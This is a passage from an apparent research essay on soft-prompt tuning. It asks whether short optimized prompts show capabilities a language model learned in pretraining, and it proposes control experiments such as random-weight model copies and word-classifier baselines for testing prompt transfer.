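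This result limits what we can infer from prompt length, Nordby's measure of how accessible a behaviour is. He defines the conditional distance as the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss below a chosen threshold *T*:

$$C = \min\{\,n : \text{the best prompt of } n \text{ tokens has loss} \le T\,\}$$

He reasons that training packs as much useful information as possible into each token, so the number of tokens shows how much information the model needs to produce the behaviour. His own tasks had no natural threshold, so he relied mainly on a variant called conditional saturation.

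A short distance shows that optimized vectors can easily produce a behaviour, but not that the model had already learned it. T5 XXL did well on SuperGLUE with one soft token, which would make the distance 1. The distance is also 1 for the random words that Kuratov and colleagues stored in one vector, which the model could not have learned in pretraining.

The measure also depends on factors other than ability. A soft token holds more numbers in a wider model, and a poor learning rate can make a behaviour look more distant than it is. Comparing a pretrained model with a randomly initialized copy of the same architecture would control for width. If four tokens were enough on the pretrained model and 400 weren't enough on the copy, the difference would be evidence about pretraining.

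### Controls for a transfer experiment

The random strings and the capitals test suggest checking whether a prompt works on examples outside its training data. A prompt trained to produce one string can store that string, but storing the training answers doesn't help a prompt for capitals when it is tested on new countries. The continent relation shows that success on new examples still doesn't establish recall, because the prompt can store a regularity that holds for the whole relation.

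Many of these regularities don't help on another task. For example, a preference for "Antarctica" is useless for naming capitals. Success on a task the prompt wasn't trained on therefore has fewer possible explanations than success on new examples of its training task. Some regularities do carry over, so a transfer experiment needs controls for them.

Word associations are the most obvious case, since "excellent" and "terrible" mean much the same in reviews of films and of laptops. A simple word-based classifier trained on film reviews would probably classify many laptop reviews correctly, and a prompt could store some of the same associations. An experimenter can train that classifier on the source task, run it unchanged on the target task, and score the transferred prompt only on the examples the classifier gets wrong. This applies Zhong and colleagues' distinction between easy and hard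 facts to task transfer.

A second control is to train the source prompt on a randomly initialized copy of the model and reuse it there on the target task. If the prompt transfers about as well as on the pretrained model, pretraining isn't needed to explain the result. A failure to transfer is less conclusive, because prompts are harder to train on random weights. A more demanding version of this control is to train all of the copy's weights on the source task.

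These controls complement the random prompt, the majority baseline (the score from always giving the most common target label) and the prompt trained on shuffled labels in the same answer format. For transfer to another model, the target model's score without a prompt also matters, because recycled prompts seemed to work only where that score beat the majority baseline.

A prompt that passes all of these tests could still have added information. Hsu and Lai's construction shows that a frozen network can carry out a general rule that exists only in its prompt, and such a rule would transfer to any task that needs it. A prompt might also add only a way to combine two skills the model already has, as in the sorting experiment.

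Training the prompt on less data would make both possibilities easier to assess, because a few hundred labels, as in CB's training set, seem too few to teach a general rule for entailment. If that prompt then worked unchanged on a different entailment dataset, on examples that a word-based classifier gets wrong, most of the ability would have to come from the model.
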